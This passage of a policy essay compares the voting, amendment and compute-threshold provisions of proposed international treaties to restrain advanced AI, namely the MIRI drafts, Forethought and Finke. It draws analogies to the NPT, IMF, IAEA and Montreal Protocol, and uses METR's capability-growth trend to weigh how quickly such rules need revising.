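Two governments could rewrite this treaty in a day, but neither could lose its seat without its own consent, even if a third country overtook it in AI. The Council could admit new members only if both existing members agreed. The rule would therefore make technical limits easy to change but entrench the distribution of power.

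Other parties would have little of the insurance that Daßler and colleagues expect weak states to demand. They would have no veto and would lose a lot by leaving. A departing state would have to give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. The remaining parties could still use force against its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. In Daßler and colleagues' model, the core can take more from the weak bloc when the bloc would lose a lot by leaving.

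States might join anyway, because the treaty would deny AI chips to those that stayed out. That could produce wide membership without much support for the rules. Forethought's survey of voting rules lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting, and compliance could be lower still where most members have no vote.

### A fixed purpose with adjustable limits

A treaty can also fix its purpose and let members change technical limits by vote. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* takes this approach. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and require governments to report runs between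 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. The limit was already below the state of the art when the drafters chose it, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used about 3 × 10²⁴.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV* separates changes to definitions and methods from amendments. Together with the article on decision-making, it creates four procedures.

| Change | Who starts it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and methods, including the training limits | The secretariat | A majority of the Executive Council |
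| Urgent changes to certain limits | The director-general | Nothing at first, but the change lapses after 30 days without the Council's approval |
| Amendment that the Council recommends | Any party, with the support of a third of the parties | No party rejects it within 90 days |
| Any other amendment | Any party, with the support of a third of the parties | Every party accepts it |

The Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten others that the parties elect for two years. None would have a veto. Ten members would make a quorum, so six could change the training limit for every party if only ten attended and all voted. If all 15 voted, it would take eight.

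Under this design, new training limits don't need ratification. Indifferent governments have held up amendments at the IAEA, but here they cannot hold up one that the Council recommends, because their silence counts as consent. A single objection still defeats an amendment, however. The draft's notes present this as following the NPT, whose amendment rule they describe as a majority of all the parties. They omit that the NPT also requires the consent of every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA Board. Even with those requirements, the NPT's rule is easier to satisfy than the draft's, which gives every party a veto.

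The five reserved seats would be harder to abolish than the permanent seats on the Security Council, because any single party could block their removal, a power that only the five permanent members have over the Council's seats. The reserved seats would be worth less because they carry no veto, but they would still go to states that the UN's founders chose in 1945 for reasons unrelated to computing.

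It is also unclear when changing a definition requires an amendment. Article XIV requires one for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose. If the Council raised the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, it would be changing one number, but it would also allow training runs a thousand times larger, which might defeat the treaty's purpose. The draft has the Council settle disputes over implementation, so the Council would probably judge whether it had exceeded its own powers.

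States with large AI industries may refuse to let a majority set a limit that could cost their companies billions. The dispute over the IMO's charge on shipping emissions arose for a similar reason. MIRI's November 2025 version, by Scher and colleagues, reuses much of the book's draft, but it lets the United States or China veto a new limit and no longer requires every party to accept an amendment.

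| Draft | Lasting advantage | To change technical limits | To amend the treaty | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Five reserved Council seats | Council majority | No objection from any party | Unlimited |
| Scher and colleagues | Control by the United States and China | Consent of both | Consent of both | Unlimited |
| Forethought | 52 percent of equity for the United States | Majority of votes | Two-thirds of votes | Interim |
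| Finke | None specified | Agreement of the parties | Not specified | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |

### Five members and a rapid riser

A body could fail to update its members' votes even when everyone agrees on the data. In an invented example, five members hold votes in proportion to their computing capacity at the founding. Any amendment, including a change in votes, needs 80 percent of the votes, so a member or group with more than 20 percent can block it. Member D's capacity then quadruples from 10 to 40 while the others' stays the same, which raises total capacity from 100 to 130.

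| Member | Capacity and votes at founding | Later capacity | Accurate later share | Could block alone with accurate votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 34.6% | Yes, as before |
| B | 25 | 25 | 19.2% | No, but it could before |
| C | 12 | 12 | 9.2% | No |
| D | 10 | 40 | 30.8% | Yes, but it could not before |
| E | 8 | 8 | 6.2% | No |

Updating the votes to accurate shares would end B's power to block amendments, since the other four would hold 80.8 percent. But the update is itself an amendment, and it must pass under the old shares, which give the other four only 75 percent. If B refuses, the old shares remain in force.

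B might agree if the others raised the amendment threshold to 85 percent, because it could then block amendments with 19.2 percent. The United States obtained a similar exchange at the IMF in 1978. But the higher threshold would also let C and E, with 15.4 percent between them, block an amendment together, making later reforms harder for everyone.

The founders could avoid B's refusal by writing a formula into the treaty and recalculating votes every year, as Intelsat did from 1973. B would then bargain before it joined, perhaps for a guaranteed minimum share. The formula would also reward growth in computing capacity, an awkward incentive for a body meant to restrain AI development. If B expanded its capacity by about 5 percent, from 25 to just over 26.25, it would stay above 20 percent and keep its power to block.

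If the founding rules persist mainly because of inherited privilege, B keeps its votes and D stays frustrated. If they persist mainly because of continuing power, D threatens to leave. Without D, the remaining members would have only 69 percent of the five countries' computing capacity, so they would have a reason to put pressure on B.

### Seventeen doublings

Many arguments for flexible rules rest on the pace of AI. The IMF's governors approved their last major realignment of quotas in December 2010, and it took effect about 61 months later, in January 2016. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and counts a length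 as within reach if a model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

If that trend held for 61 months, task length would double about 17 times and grow by a factor of roughly 130,000. A model that started with one-hour tasks would end with tasks that take a person about 65 years of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but even two years of it would bring six or seven doublings.

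| Procedure | Time | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency limit in the MIRI drafts, before the Council must approve it | 30 days | 0.3 |
| Silent approval of an amendment in the book's draft | 90 days | 0.8 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment, after formal notice | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Interval between review conferences in the MIRI drafts | 3 years | 10 |
| Finke's first term | 5 years | 17 |
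| IMF reform, from approval to taking effect | 61 months | 17 |

These figures are a strong argument against a capability threshold that changes only by ratified amendment, because the threshold could be badly out of date before the first revision took effect. They also count against relying on a review after three or five years to correct a technical limit. They do not show how far a limit on training should be lowered, because part of the trend comes from larger training runs, which the limit would prevent.

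The comparison shows much less about votes. METR's trend describes how fast the leading models improve, but the case for reallocating votes depends on how members compare with each other. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. At METR's rate, that lead means American models can handle tasks almost four times as long. If the lead stayed at seven months, the ratio would be the same after 17 doublings, and voting shares based on it would not need to change.

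A seven-month lead is still short compared with a 61-month ratification, so the two countries could change places while an amendment was pending. Founders would need evidence on how often countries overtake one another, and how long they stay ahead, to know how often to update votes.

### A dated list of privileged AI states

If a treaty gave special voting rights to every state that had trained a model above a certain size before a past date, no other state could gain those rights by racing to build a large enough model. The same reasoning was the strongest argument for the NPT's 1967 cutoff date.

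The argument carries over only in part. Nuclear-weapon status exempts its holders from a ban that binds everyone else, so a movable date would have rewarded states for acquiring the weapons. In the MIRI drafts, the training limit applies to the United States and China too. A list would give the states on it control over the treaty without letting them do what it forbids. If founders based this control on current computing capacity instead, they would reward states for building more, as in the case of member B. But they could also base it on something harmless, such as budget contributions, and would then not need a closed class to prevent a race.

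A list of AI powers would also become outdated if their ranking changed, as the Security Council's permanent seats show. A criterion for updating the list would not guarantee turnover, judging by the IAEA Board. But the IAEA's members did remove the suppliers named in its Statute, none of which could veto the change.

If the United States and China will join only with special rights, founders could compromise by listing them as holders of those rights but letting the other parties amend the list without their consent. Both countries might reject this, as the great powers probably would have in 1945. An expiry clause for the list might be easier to accept, because it would at least give them control for a known period.

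### A compute threshold in the treaty

A limit on training computation, measured in FLOP, is easier to verify than a limit on what a model can do. *If Anyone Builds It* would have preferred to limit abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Writing the computation limit into the treaty would also make it hard for governments to weaken under commercial pressure. But as algorithms and data improve, developers can train more capable models with the same computation, so a fixed limit becomes looser in practice.

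The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is a better model for changing the compute limit. The drafts differ on where that limit should start. Forethought would require approval only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Founders might agree on a procedure for adjusting the limit even if they can't agree on its starting value.

Voting safeguards could make that easier. A treaty might let each decision change the limit by at most a factor of ten, and require separate majorities among states with large AI industries and among all other states. It might also require more votes to loosen the limit than to tighten it. Under the book's draft, six states could be enough to do either. Under Scher and colleagues' version, an emergency reduction would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either government could restore the looser limit by not approving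 the reduction.

Even an adjustable limit on computation might entirely miss powerful AI if researchers found a way to build it without large numbers of specialized chips. According to the notes to the book's draft, the treaty would then probably need an update. Similarly, the parties to the Montreal Protocol needed a ratified amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons. Under the book's draft, any party could block an equivalent change if that change required an amendment.

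### If a review fails

Both MIRI drafts call for a review conference every three years but give it no power of its own to change the text. Such clauses have a poor record, as the IMF's quota reviews show. Intelsat's members did replace their interim terms, but the United States had reasons to agree apart from the review clause.

Forethought sets a deadline for definitive arrangements but doesn't say what happens if members miss it. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep its 52 percent and have little reason to hurry.

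Under Finke's default, by contrast, the agreement ends unless the parties act. This removes the advantage of waiting, but it could give leverage to whichever state was best prepared to resume unrestricted development. It could also end a limit that every party wanted, merely because they disagreed about its replacement.

Founders could set different defaults for limits and privileges. If a review failed, the limits on training would stay in force, while reserved seats, vetoes and outdated voting shares would end unless members voted to renew them. In the five-member example, the treaty could recalculate votes on a fixed date unless members holding 80 percent of the votes chose to keep the old shares. B's 25 percent is enough to preserve its position under the ordinary rule, but it would fall far short under this one.

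None of the drafts contains this combination, and neither do the NPT or the founding treaties of the UN, the IMF and the IAEA. A state that lost its privilege could still leave in response, and the training limits would then no longer bind it. The threat to leave would be most serious from the United States or China, so a default that worked against B might fail against A.
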